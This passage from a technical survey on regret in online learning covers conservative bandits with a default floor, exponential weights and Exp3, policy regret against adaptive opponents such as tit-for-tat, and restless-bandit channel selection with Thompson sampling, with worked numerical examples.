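Ignoring constants, an algorithm with ten arms and 10,000 steps can guarantee regret of √(9 × 10,000) = 300 against every arm. If the guarantee for one arm falls to 100, the guarantee for some other arm must be at least 9 × 10,000/100 = 900. If the guarantee for a second arm also falls, to 200, the other eight can do no better than 1,600 each.

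Lattimore also gives an algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, that reaches the frontier up to a constant factor. It did well in the simulations above but broke the floor early. Like UCB, it scores each arm by its average plus a margin, but it then subtracts R_i/T, where R_i is the regret the firm will accept relative to that arm. With guarantees of 100 for the default and 900 for the alternative, the deductions are 0.01 and 0.09. An alternative better than the default by less than 0.08 may therefore never displace it, and missing a gap of 0.08 for 10,000 steps adds up to a regret of 800. In Lattimore's simulations with ten arms, the algorithm did better than its balanced counterpart when the best arm was one of the two most favoured, and worse when the best arm was one of the other eight.

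With full information, favouring one arm adds much less regret relative to the others. If the learner starts with arm weights ρ_i that sum to 1, it can keep its regret relative to each arm i to order √(T ln(1/ρ_i)). Equal weights for ten arms give about 152 over 10,000 steps. If the default has weight 1 − 1/T and the other arms share the remaining 1/T equally, regret relative to the default falls to about 1, while regret relative to each other arm rises only to about 338.

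| Feedback | Guarantee for the default | Guarantee for each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, balanced | 300 | 300 |
| Bandit, default favoured | 100 | 900 |
| Bandit, default strongly favoured | 9 | 10,000 |
| Full information, balanced | 152 | 152 |
| Full information, default strongly favoured | 1 | 338 |

A learner with full information can follow the default and still see what the alternatives would have earned, but under bandit feedback it has to give up the default's reward to find out. Lattimore calls his results "elegant, but disappointing" because keeping worst-case regret relative to one arm below a constant makes the worst-case regret relative to all the others grow in proportion to T.

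A default that randomises over every arm is an exception, because following it also produces data about the alternatives. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses this to keep regret to order log T relative to such a default and nearly order √T relative to the best fixed action. For Zonlex, whose default is a single page, a percentage floor protects income at a much lower cost than a fixed cap.

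### Defaults that depend on the customer

A default can be a policy rather than a single arm, such as an online shop's existing rule for choosing an advertisement for each visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by a list of features and assumes that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Its algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weight vectors that are plausible given the data. It picks the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, and plays it only if the floor would hold under the least favourable ones. Otherwise it follows the default policy. The extra regret caused by the floor does not grow with the horizon.

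In practice these algorithms are often too cautious. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the floor exactly, and its regret was almost as low as plain UCB's. The ordinary version had much higher regret, so most of the loss came from loose lower bounds. These can be very loose. With the simplest margins in Wu and colleagues' paper, four alternatives and δ = 1/10,000, an arm with mean 0.6 needs about 140 pulls before its average exceeds its margin, and until then the algorithm counts those pulls as earning nothing.

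Garcelon and colleagues replace the sum of lower bounds on past plays with the total reward received, minus an allowance for random variation. If the most promising action fails the safety test, their algorithm chooses the most promising one that passes, whereas CLUCB returns to the default. Checking the floor only periodically, as a manager might, reduces regret further.

A stricter floor applies to the money actually received and must hold with certainty. A start-up with debts to pay may need this. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) guarantees such a floor when the default pays a known constant amount and other rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its algorithm, GenCB, tries an alternative only if the floor would hold even with a reward of zero. In the running example, the first trial again requires nine default plays beforehand. If that trial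 pays 1, the algorithm can run two more immediately, even if both pay nothing. Although the guarantee is stronger, the extra regret still does not depend on the horizon.

Some systems show a user two items and learn only which one the user prefers, without observing a numerical reward. Developers use the same kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that CLUCB's safety test can lead to linear regret in this setting, even if the default's quality is known exactly. Comparisons reveal only differences in quality, so a lower bound on the total quality shown may never become tight. Deb and colleagues instead score each item by its probability of beating the best one available, and require the better item in each pair to keep up with the default.

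Falling back on the default also creates a new problem, because comparing the default with itself provides no information. The algorithm therefore pairs the default with whichever promising item would be most informative. The pair still meets the floor because its score is that of the better item. For linear preferences, the extra regret again does not grow with the horizon.

### When trials change what happens next

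In a Markov decision process, returning to the default may not restore the budget. If a warehouse tries a large order and the goods don't sell, it keeps paying for storage after returning to its usual ordering rule, so the rule earns less than it would have if the warehouse had followed it throughout. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare the expected reward of the sequence of policies actually used with that of following the default from the beginning. They reject a floor on realised rewards because bad luck could make even the optimal policy violate it. They also reject comparing long-run averages because that ignores the current state.

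Their algorithm, CUCRL2, estimates the rewards and transition probabilities and uses pessimistic estimates to decide whether a new policy is safe. Its regret is still of order √T, but the number of steps spent on the default may also grow as √T. The analysis assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, and the bound depends on how long this takes in the slowest case. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid that dependence.

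One test of CUCRL2 used a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The default earned 0.565 per step and the optimal policy 0.603. Over the first 15,000 steps of 100 runs, CUCRL2 always kept its income at or above the floor, while the same algorithm without the safety test often fell below it, especially when α was small.

Episodes make the problem easier, because each one starts over and playing the default for an episode always adds to the budget. Yang and colleagues show that for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the least extra regret the floor must add has the same form as in a bandit, with SAH³ in place of K. μ₀ and Δ are now the default's value and its gap to the optimal policy over a whole episode.

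A cumulative floor allows a disastrous episode if earlier episodes built up enough surplus to offset it, which would be unacceptable if each episode were a patient's treatment. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give every episode its own exploration budget. Some recent work on linear bandits goes further and imposes the floor at every step, as in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), where several learners cooperate, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), where the learner faces several related tasks. Zonlex could not test a new page under such a rule, because any untried page might earn nothing and past income could not cover the loss. Learning is possible in these linear problems because similar actions have similar rewards, so the learner can start with small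 departures from the default.

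## Playing against an opponent who adapts

Each of Zonlex's pages has a fixed average reward, so past clicks are evidence about future ones. In a repeated game, an opponent can change the reward for each action from one round to the next. No policy is optimal against every opponent, because the player must make the first move without knowing which opponent it faces, just as a gambler must first choose between two arms without being able to tell them apart.

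A player who randomises can at least stop an opponent like the owner of the rigged casino from predicting every move. The usual reference is the best fixed action in hindsight, as in Hannan's repeated game. The player cannot know in advance which action that will be, but a simple randomised algorithm can earn nearly as much.

### Exponential weights

The algorithm, also called Hedge, needs full information. It starts by giving every action a weight of 1, and in each round it does the following:

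1. It picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. It sees the reward g_i of every action i, between 0 and 1, and multiplies that action's weight by exp(ηg_i).

The learning rate η controls how quickly the probabilities move towards the actions that have done well.

The proof of its regret bound follows the sum of the weights, as in Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019). Let G_i be the total reward of action i and G the algorithm's expected total. The sum starts at K and ends at no less than exp(ηG_i), because that is action i's own weight. In each round the logarithm of the sum rises by at most η times the algorithm's expected reward, plus η²/8. (The last term comes from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables.) The sum of the weights can therefore become large only if the algorithm itself earns a lot. Adding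 up the rounds gives ηG_i ≤ ln K + ηG + η²T/8, or

G_i − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the algorithm takes too long to move away from equal weights. A large η makes the second term large because the algorithm responds too strongly to individual rounds. With η = √(8 ln K / T), the two terms are equal and the regret is at most √(T ln K / 2), which has the same form as the bound in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026). Over 100 rounds, the bound is 5.9 for two actions and 18.6 for 1,000 actions, because it depends on K only through ln K.

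No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(T log K). If every action pays 1 or 0 each round on the toss of its own fair coin, every policy expects to earn T/2, but the best of the K actions in hindsight earns about √(T ln K / 2) more than that when K and T are large.

This choice of η requires the player to know the horizon. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a version whose learning rate falls over time and whose regret is at most √(T ln K) at every horizon. This bound is 8.3 in the example with two actions, which is √2 times the bound when T is known.

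Under bandit feedback, the player sees only the reward of the action it picked in each round. The Exp3 algorithm estimates the rewards of all actions by dividing the observed reward by the probability of picking that action and assigning zero to the others. If it picks an action with probability one in ten, for example, it multiplies the observed reward by ten, which makes the estimate correct on average. The estimates for rarely chosen actions are very noisy, though, and the regret bound rises to order √(KT log K).

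### References that switch

Low regret relative to the best fixed action is of little use if every fixed action does badly. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds, another gives 1 in even rounds, and both give 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the best fixed action earns T/2 and the best switching sequence earns T. A player who chooses by coin toss in every round also earns T/2 on average, so their expected regret is zero relative to the best fixed action and T/2 relative to the best sequence.

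But we can't use the best sequence in hindsight as the reference in every game. If the opponent tosses a coin in each round to decide which action gives a reward, every policy has an expected total reward of T/2, while the best sequence earns T. Every policy's expected regret relative to that sequence is therefore linear in T.

A compromise is to allow the reference at most s switches. Exponential weights can do badly even when s = 1. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 50 rounds and action B gives a reward of 1 in each of the next 50. After round 50, with the learning rate above, A's weight is about 130,000 times B's, and B's weight doesn't catch up until the game ends 50 rounds later. The algorithm's expected total reward is 49.5, which is only 0.5 less than that of the best fixed action, but 50.5 less than that of a sequence with one switch.

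*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) describes the standard remedy, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's Fixed Share algorithm. It updates the weights as before, then redistributes a small part of the total among all the actions. If it redistributes 2 percent equally between A and B, B's probability never falls below 1 percent, and B becomes the more likely choice within 20 rounds of the change. But the algorithm also keeps giving weight to B during long periods when A is better. Hu trains a neural network to decide how much weight to redistribute and to which actions. In a simulated test, this method had lower regret than fixed rules in all seven families of changing environments.

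This reference is much harder to match than a fixed action because it allows many more sequences. With two actions, 100 rounds and at most five switches, there are about 151 million sequences. Treating each one as a single action in the exponential-weights bound gives a regret of at most 30.7, compared with 5.9 for fixed actions. In general, with K actions, T rounds and at most s switches, the bound is of order √(sT log(KT)), so regret can still be sublinear if the number of switches grows slowly enough.

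### References with a memory

A reference policy can also base its next action on the rewards it has received. In *Chasing Ghosts*, Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz (2014) call such references stateful policies and give the example of a driver with three routes to work. The driver hears of a rule that picks today's route based on yesterday's satisfaction, scored from 0 to 1: route 1 if the score was between 1/3 and 2/3, route 2 if it was below 1/6 or above 5/6, and route 3 otherwise. The rule supposedly works very well from the right starting route, but nobody knows which route that is, so there are three reference policies, one for each starting route.

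With full information, the driver can work out what each of the three policies would have done and earned, and treat them as three actions in exponential weights, which gives regret of order √T. Under bandit feedback he cannot do this. Once he takes a different route from the reference, he no longer sees the reference's rewards, so he does not know which route it would take the next day. He may never find out which of the three policies is best, even if one earns 1 every day and the others earn 0.

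Sublinear regret is still possible, but only barely. By guessing at random, the driver has some chance of picking the best policy at the right point in its sequence. He can then follow it by observing his own rewards, but he cannot tell whether he guessed correctly. In the simplest case, the best policy earns the same reward every day, so the driver can explore until he notices the repeated value, then guess again whenever he earns less. Feige and colleagues extend this idea to arbitrary rewards with an algorithm whose regret is of order T/log^(1/4) T, apart from a log log T factor. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order T/log^(3/2) T.

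At these rates, the average regret per round falls extremely slowly. With regret growing as √T, the average at T = 1,000 halves by T = 4,000. At the rate of the lower bound, it halves by about T = 58,000, and at the algorithm's rate, by about T = 10⁴⁸.

| Reference | Regret with full information | Regret under bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed action | √(T log K) | √(KT log K) |
| Best sequence with at most s switches | √(sT log(KT)) | √(KsT log(KT)) |
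| Best of a few stateful policies | √T | Between T/log^(3/2) T and about T/log^(1/4) T |
| Best sequence of any kind | T | T |

### The minimax strategy as reference

In some games the player already has a safe strategy. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the minimax strategy has the best guaranteed average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each move with probability 1/3. This strategy breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock, whom the player could beat every time with paper.

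An ordinary learning algorithm would learn to play paper, but it might lose on the order of √T to a skilled opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that a player can have most of both advantages under bandit feedback. The comparator is a mixed strategy that plays each action with probability at least δ. The paper's algorithm has expected regret of at most 1 relative to this comparator over the whole game, and of order √T/δ, up to logarithms, relative to the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In rock-paper-scissors, δ is 1/3.

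The algorithm works in phases. In each round it follows a learning algorithm with probability α and the comparator otherwise. With costs between 0 and 1, let R = √(2T ln K)/δ, which is a bound on the learning algorithm's regret within a phase. The procedure is:

1. It starts with α = 1/R, so it nearly always follows the comparator.
2. It estimates the cost of every action, as Exp3 does, by dividing the observed cost by the probability of the action.
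3. If the estimates show that some strategy has beaten the comparator by more than 2R in the current phase, it doubles α, restarts the learning algorithm and begins a new phase.
4. Once α reaches 1, it stops using the comparator.

In a phase with a given α, the player can lose at most αR relative to the comparator, because the learning algorithm makes only a share α of the choices. This is 1 in the opening phase, then 2, then 4, and so on. But a phase ends only after some strategy has beaten the comparator by more than 2R. The learning algorithm is at most R behind that strategy, so it has beaten the comparator by at least R itself, and the player has gained at least αR. After three completed phases, for example, the player has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and can lose at most 8 in the fourth. The total loss never exceeds 1. (These sums use estimated costs, but the estimates are correct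 on average.)

The comparator must be random, because Lattimore's trade-off rules out such a guarantee against a comparator that always plays a single action. A comparator that mixes tries every action at least δT times on average, and a learner can imitate it without adding regret relative to it. Imitating it also keeps every estimated loss at or below 2/δ while α is at most 1/2, because the learner then plays every action with probability at least δ/2.

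A small δ still makes learning slow. In Müller and colleagues' lower bound, the comparator plays one action with probability 1 − δ and another with probability δ, and the second action is either slightly better or slightly worse. An algorithm that keeps its regret constant relative to the comparator can't try the second action much more than δT times while that action might be worse. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that is about 100 trials, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.1. If the second action is better by that much and the algorithm misses it, the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000. In general, this regret is of order √(T/δ), which approaches T as δ falls towards 1/T. The upper bound of √T/δ is larger, although Müller and colleagues close the gap for costs drawn from a fixed distribution.

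The constants also matter at realistic horizons. Suppose the opponent plays rock in all 10,000 rounds, and the penalty is 0 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1 for a loss. R is then about 445. Paper beats the comparator by 1/2 per round, so each phase lasts roughly 1,800 rounds, and α is only about 0.07 at the end of the game. In a game of 100,000 rounds, α reaches 1 after about 62,000.

In Müller and colleagues' experiments, the phased algorithm progressed much faster than these constants suggest. They played Kuhn poker, a three-card game, with five matches of 1,000 rounds for each pairing. The minimax strategy never uses some actions, so they ran their algorithm only on the ones it does use, for which δ is 1/3. Neither their algorithm nor the minimax strategy lost money to the other algorithms, while an ordinary learning algorithm lost to both. Against an opponent who always bet with the worst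 card, the minimax strategy gained nothing extra, while the phased algorithm played cautiously at first and then exploited the mistake almost as well as possible.

However, restricting the actions can reduce winnings. The ordinary algorithm eventually overtook the phased one when the opponent played at random half the time, because it could use actions that the minimax strategy never plays. But when the opponent played at random only 5 percent of the time, the ordinary algorithm lost money throughout, while the phased one won steadily.

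An even less demanding reference is the amount per round that a player who knew the game could guarantee without randomising. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses regret relative to this value, with rewards between −1 and 1. If randomising would guarantee Δ more per round, an existing bandit algorithm has regret of at most 8√(KT) + 2 − ΔT, which is at most 16K/Δ + 2 for any horizon. If randomising guarantees nothing extra because the game has a strict equilibrium in single actions, regret grows only as log T. By contrast, regret of order √T relative to the best fixed action is generally unavoidable, even in simple games.

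### Opponents who react

So far, we have assumed that the reference policy faces the same opponent moves as the player. Müller and colleagues' promise of exploiting weak opponents also depends on this assumption. If the opponent notices that the player has started to exploit a mistake, it may switch to the minimax strategy, and the expected gains disappear. They leave open how far their results extend to such opponents.

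The prisoner's dilemma shows what can go wrong. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move.

Over 100 rounds, constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Ordinary regret relative to constant cooperation holds the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Cooperating against those moves would have earned 3, so the ordinary regret is 3 − 104 = −101. But if the player had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have cooperated every time, and the player would have earned 300. Policy regret includes the opponent's reactions to the reference policy's actions, so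 it is 300 − 104 = 196.

| Player's policy | Total reward | Compared with | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | Always cooperate | −101 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | Always defect | 200 | −196 |

Ordinary regret ranks the two policies in the wrong order. (Constant cooperation is not quite optimal either. Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last earns 302.)

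Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the term policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because of this problem. They point out that an algorithm can reduce its ordinary regret without earning more. Suppose one action always provokes the opponent into making every action equally bad in the next round. An algorithm that keeps repeating that action has almost no ordinary regret, because after the first round any other action would have done just as badly.

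Sometimes a player cannot keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. Against tit-for-tat, each cooperative move earns 1 or 2 less than defecting in the same round would. A policy with sublinear ordinary regret relative to constant defection must therefore defect in nearly every round. It earns about 1 per round, while constant cooperation would earn 3, so its policy regret is linear. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that this conflict can arise even when the opponent remembers only a few past moves. They construct rewards for which every sequence of actions with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

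### When low policy regret is possible

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent who reacts only to the first move. The opponent finds the action the algorithm is most likely to choose first, which has a probability of at least 1/K when there are K actions. If the algorithm chooses it, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds, and otherwise every action has a loss of 0. The algorithm's expected loss over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/K, while always playing any other action would have given a loss of 0. Its ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

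A player can achieve low policy regret if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the player's last m actions. The player can use any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret, repeating each action it chooses for a batch of τ rounds and giving it the batch's average loss as if it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent is reacting only to the current action, so the losses are the same as if the player had always played it.

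Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round, so m = 1. With batches of ten rounds, cooperating throughout a batch earns an average of 3 per round if the previous batch was also cooperative and 2.7 if it was not. Defecting throughout earns 1.4 per round after a cooperative batch and 1 after a batch of defection. An algorithm that compares these averages learns to cooperate, while one that compares payoffs from single rounds learns to defect.

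If R(J) bounds the original algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds, the policy regret of the slowed-down version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term, which covers the rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to earlier actions, but they also give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the player would hold each action for about 100 rounds and make about 10,000 decisions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether a better rate was possible. Two years later, Dekel and others proved that no better rate is possible under bandit feedback, even if the opponent's only reaction is an added loss when the player changes actions.

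The reference can also be a whole policy instead of a fixed action. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers an opponent who responds to the player's last m policies. It scores the reference as if the opponent had, from the start, played the response they would settle on if the player never changed policy. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection would count as earning 100, without the extra 4 from the opening round.

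An opponent in a game usually pursues its own interests rather than trying to maximise the player's regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that this can remove the conflict between the two kinds of regret. If both players use exponential weights or Exp3, each changes its probabilities by only about 1/√T per round. Changing the player's last m moves would therefore barely affect the opponent's current behaviour, and the difference adds up to order m√T over the game. Both players then have sublinear regret of both kinds.

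This result is limited because the definition changes only the reference's last m moves in each round. An opponent who learns slowly might respond very differently to hundreds of rounds of cooperation, and the definition doesn't account for that.

If all players have sublinear ordinary regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action while the others carried on as before. If they have sublinear policy regret, it approaches a policy equilibrium, in which no player would gain by such a switch once the others' reactions are taken into account. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria are not coarse correlated equilibria. For example, suppose a player earns 3/4 per round from action a and could earn 1 from action b, but the opponent would respond to b by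 reducing all payoffs to zero. Staying with a is a policy equilibrium, although a player minimising ordinary regret would switch to b.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, let the reference react to the opponent as well, and change its strategy over time. Under their measure, two players who both use tit-for-tat have sublinear regret, whereas tit-for-tat has linear regret under the ordinary measure. The two players earn 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 for mutual defection. The broader reference also makes learning harder. Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear regret requires limits on how much the reference's strategy varies and on how strongly both the reference and the opponents depend on the past. Within such limits, their algorithms reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs in experiments with the stag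 hunt, a game in which cooperation gives the highest payoff, but only if both players choose it.

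## Choosing communication channels when the optimal policy cannot be computed

In some problems, a best policy exists, but computing it would take too long even for someone who knew every probability. Researchers then use a reference policy that is good and that they can compute, and ask how quickly a learner who starts without knowing the probabilities can match it.

Restless bandits, which Peter Whittle introduced in 1988, are a standard example. Each arm has a state that determines its reward, and the state can change at every step whether or not anyone plays the arm. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (Dance and Silander, 2017) is motivated by street parking, where a city has a few portable cameras and must choose which streets to watch while the number of parked cars changes on all of them.

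### The two-state channel model

Suppose a radio transmitter can use N of K channels at each step. Using a channel earns 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. A bad channel turns good at the next step with probability p₀₁, and a good one stays good with probability p₁₁. Engineers call this the Gilbert–Elliott model. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (Liu and Zhao, 2008) applies it to radios that look for frequencies their main users have left idle.

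The transmitter sees the state of a channel only when it uses it. For each of the others it can keep a belief b, the probability that the channel is good given what it last observed. After each step without an observation, the belief changes to

b′ = b p₁₁ + (1 − b) p₀₁.

A channel with p₀₁ = 0.3 and p₁₁ = 0.7 tends to stay in its current state. The belief is 0.3 one step after a failure, 0.42 after two steps and 0.468 after three, and it keeps rising towards 0.5. This limit is the long-run share of time that the channel is good, p₀₁/(p₀₁ + 1 − p₁₁).

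### Why the optimal policy is out of reach

A good policy must weigh the reward from using a channel against the value of learning its state, for all channels together. As with ordinary arms, there are soon too many combined records for backward induction. If the system restarts every 50 steps, each channel's record can take up to 150 forms, depending on the last result and how long ago it was, so eight channels have about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations.

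Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that computing an optimal policy for restless bandits in general is PSPACE-hard, even when all the parameters are known and the arms change state deterministically. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A fast algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in this class, which includes all of NP, and is therefore unlikely to exist. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, quotes Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's remark that this is "much more convincing evidence of intractability than NP-hardness".

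Approximation is no easier in general. Guha, Munagala and Shi (2007) note in *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* that even deciding whether any policy can earn more than zero is PSPACE-hard. A fast algorithm that always earned even 1 percent of the optimum would answer that question. However, the channel model is easier to approximate than the hardest restless bandits. When channel states tend to persist and the transmitter uses one channel at a time, Guha and colleagues' policy is fast to compute and earns roughly half the optimum or more.

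### Three references that can be computed

The simplest reference always uses the same N channels, those that are good most often in the long run, but it can be very weak. Suppose there are 100 channels, each good 1 percent of the time in spells averaging 10,000 steps. Any fixed channel earns 0.01 per step. A transmitter that searches for a good channel and stays on it until it fails earns about 0.6, because at least one channel is good 63 percent of the time and finding it takes about 100 steps. Guha and colleagues note that with n channels, switching can earn on the order of n times as much as the best fixed channel.

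The myopic policy makes use of recent observations:

1. It starts with each channel's long-run probability of being good as its belief.
2. It uses the N channels with the highest beliefs.
3. It sets the belief for each channel it used to p₁₁ after a success and p₀₁ after a failure.
4. It updates the other beliefs with the formula above and returns to step 2.

This maximises the reward at the current step but ignores the value of information. The Whittle index policy accounts for that value by giving each channel a score, its index, and using the N channels with the highest scores. A channel's index is defined by a hypothetical problem in which the transmitter has only that channel and receives a payment λ at every step in which it does not use it. The index is the payment at which using the channel and not using it are equally good.

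If the transmitter leaves the persistent channel alone at a belief of 0.5, the belief stays there and the transmitter collects λ at every step. If it uses the channel, it should continue until the first failure and then stop, because the belief never fully returns to 0.5 after a failure. On average it uses the channel 2.67 times and succeeds 1.67 times, so the break-even λ is 1.67/2.67 = 0.625. This index exceeds the belief because, after a success, the transmitter knows the channel is worth using again.

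| Last observation of the persistent channel | Belief | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|
| Success one step ago | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Failure one step ago | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Failure two steps ago | 0.420 | 0.482 |
| Failure three steps ago | 0.468 | 0.563 |
| None | 0.500 | 0.625 |

If we add a second channel that is good with probability 0.5 at every step, regardless of its past, its index is 0.5 because using it reveals nothing useful. Suppose the transmitter can use only one channel at a time. The myopic policy stops using the persistent channel after its first failure and never returns, because the belief that it is good stays below 0.5, so the policy earns 0.5 per step from then on. After a failure, the Whittle policy uses the second channel for two steps and then tries the persistent one again, which earns 0.561 per step in the long run. No policy does better here, since using the second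 channel is equivalent to receiving a fixed reward of 0.5.

With more channels the Whittle policy is only a heuristic. It comes from a relaxed problem in which the transmitter must use N channels on average instead of exactly N at every step. Whittle conjectured that the loss per arm would vanish as the number of arms grew. In 1990 Weber and Weiss found counterexamples, as well as conditions under which the conjecture holds. Liu and Zhao derived a formula for the index in the channel model and showed that if all channels have the same parameters, the Whittle and myopic policies coincide and are sometimes optimal. But in a problem about replacing machines, Guha and colleagues found that the Whittle policy can be worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of machines. The formula also assumes an infinite horizon, whereas at the last step before a restart, information has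 no value and the myopic choice is best.

### A mapping from parameters to policies

All three references depend on the channel parameters, which the learner doesn't know. *Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Episodic Restless Bandit Problems* (Jung and Tewari, 2019) covers all three by defining a mapping μ from the system's parameters θ to a deterministic policy μ(θ). If the true parameters are θ*, the reference policy is μ(θ*). One mapping returns the best fixed channels for θ, and another returns the Whittle policy for θ. In a warehouse, a mapping could turn the distribution of demand into a base-stock policy, which refills the stock to a fixed level.

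Their learner uses Thompson sampling, a method that goes back to William Thompson's work on medical trials. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible set of parameters. The system restarts every L steps, and in each episode the learner does the following:

1. It draws parameters θ′ at random from its current probabilities.
2. It computes the policy μ(θ′), as if θ′ were the truth.
3. It follows that policy for all L steps.
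4. It updates its probabilities using the results.

Jung and Tewari bound the Bayesian regret, which is the regret relative to μ(θ*) averaged over the prior. Over T steps it is at most of order

√(K L³ N³ T log T).

The proof relies on a symmetry. Given the data so far, the learner's probabilities describe both the true parameters and the ones it draws, so θ* and θ′ have the same distribution. Let V(π, θ) be the expected reward of policy π over one episode with parameters θ. Then V(μ(θ*), θ*) and V(μ(θ′), θ′) have the same average, and the average regret of the episode is the average of

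V(μ(θ′), θ′) − V(μ(θ′), θ*).

Both terms now contain the policy the learner follows. The regret has become a prediction error, equal to the policy's expected reward if θ′ were true minus its actual expected reward.

The rest of the proof bounds this error. To predict rewards, the learner needs each channel's probability of success, given its last result and how long ago that was. There are 3KL of these probabilities, or 1,200 for eight channels and 50 steps. After n observations of one of them, the error in its estimate is of order 1/√n. Each error can affect the rest of the episode, where the total reward is at most LN. The learner makes NT observations in total, and the errors add up to at most about √(KL × NT). Multiplying by LN gives the bound, apart from the logarithm.

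The bound does not scale with the very large number of combined records because the channels change independently. Treating each possible policy as one action in Exp3 would not work as well. If each channel has two parameters and each parameter can take nine values, eight channels have 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible sets of parameters, and each set may lead to a different policy.

Even so, the bound is too loose to predict performance. With eight channels, three in use and 50 steps per episode, it exceeds the largest possible total reward until T is about 53 million, even if its leading constant is 1. The bound shows that average regret per step tends to zero, but an engineer would need simulations to find out how quickly.

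### The simulations

Jung and Tewari ran two simulations, each with 30 episodes of 50 steps. The prior gave equal probability to the values 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 for every p₀₁ and p₁₁. In the first simulation they drew the true parameters from this prior, and the transmitter used three of eight channels. The best fixed channels earned 105.4 per episode on average, the myopic policy 110.3 and the Whittle policy 111.4. The learner's regret relative to each reference grew more slowly than √T.

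The second simulation used two of four channels, with (p₀₁, p₁₁) set to (0.3, 0.7), (0.4, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), so every channel was good half the time. The values per episode were 50.2 for the best fixed channels, 54.6 for the myopic policy and 55.6 for the Whittle policy. The exact value for any two fixed channels is 50, so the extra 0.2 is simulation error. The gap of 1 between the myopic and Whittle policies could also be partly error, but a later simulation, in *Thompson Sampling in Non-Episodic Restless Bandits* (Jung, Abeille and Tewari, 2019), gave similar results for the same channels without restarts. Its averages per step were 1.00, 1.09 and 1.12, or 50, 54.5 and 56 over 50 steps.

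Suppose some learner earns 54 per episode on these channels, or 1,620 over the 30 episodes. Its regret depends heavily on the reference:

| Reference | Value over 30 episodes | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed channels | 1,506 | −114 |
| Myopic policy | 1,638 | 18 |
| Whittle policy | 1,668 | 48 |

Jung and Tewari's learner does not have large negative regret relative to the fixed channels, because a weak mapping also weakens the learner. If μ returns fixed channels, the learner uses fixed channels throughout each episode and earns about 50, whatever it has learned. Its regret relative to that reference is then close to zero from the first episode, but its regret relative to the Whittle policy is about 160 over 30 episodes. In the simulation, the learner's value per episode approached that of the reference policy that supplied its mapping, most slowly for the myopic policy. Low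 regret therefore shows that the learner performs about as well as the reference policy its mapping supplies, but judging the mapping itself requires a separate comparison.

### When regret can be negative

Bayesian regret is an average over possible systems, but an engineer has only one system. If regret is never negative, a bound on the average also limits the regret in each case. Suppose θ* has prior probability q. Its regret contributes q times R(θ*) to the average, and the other contributions are at least zero, so

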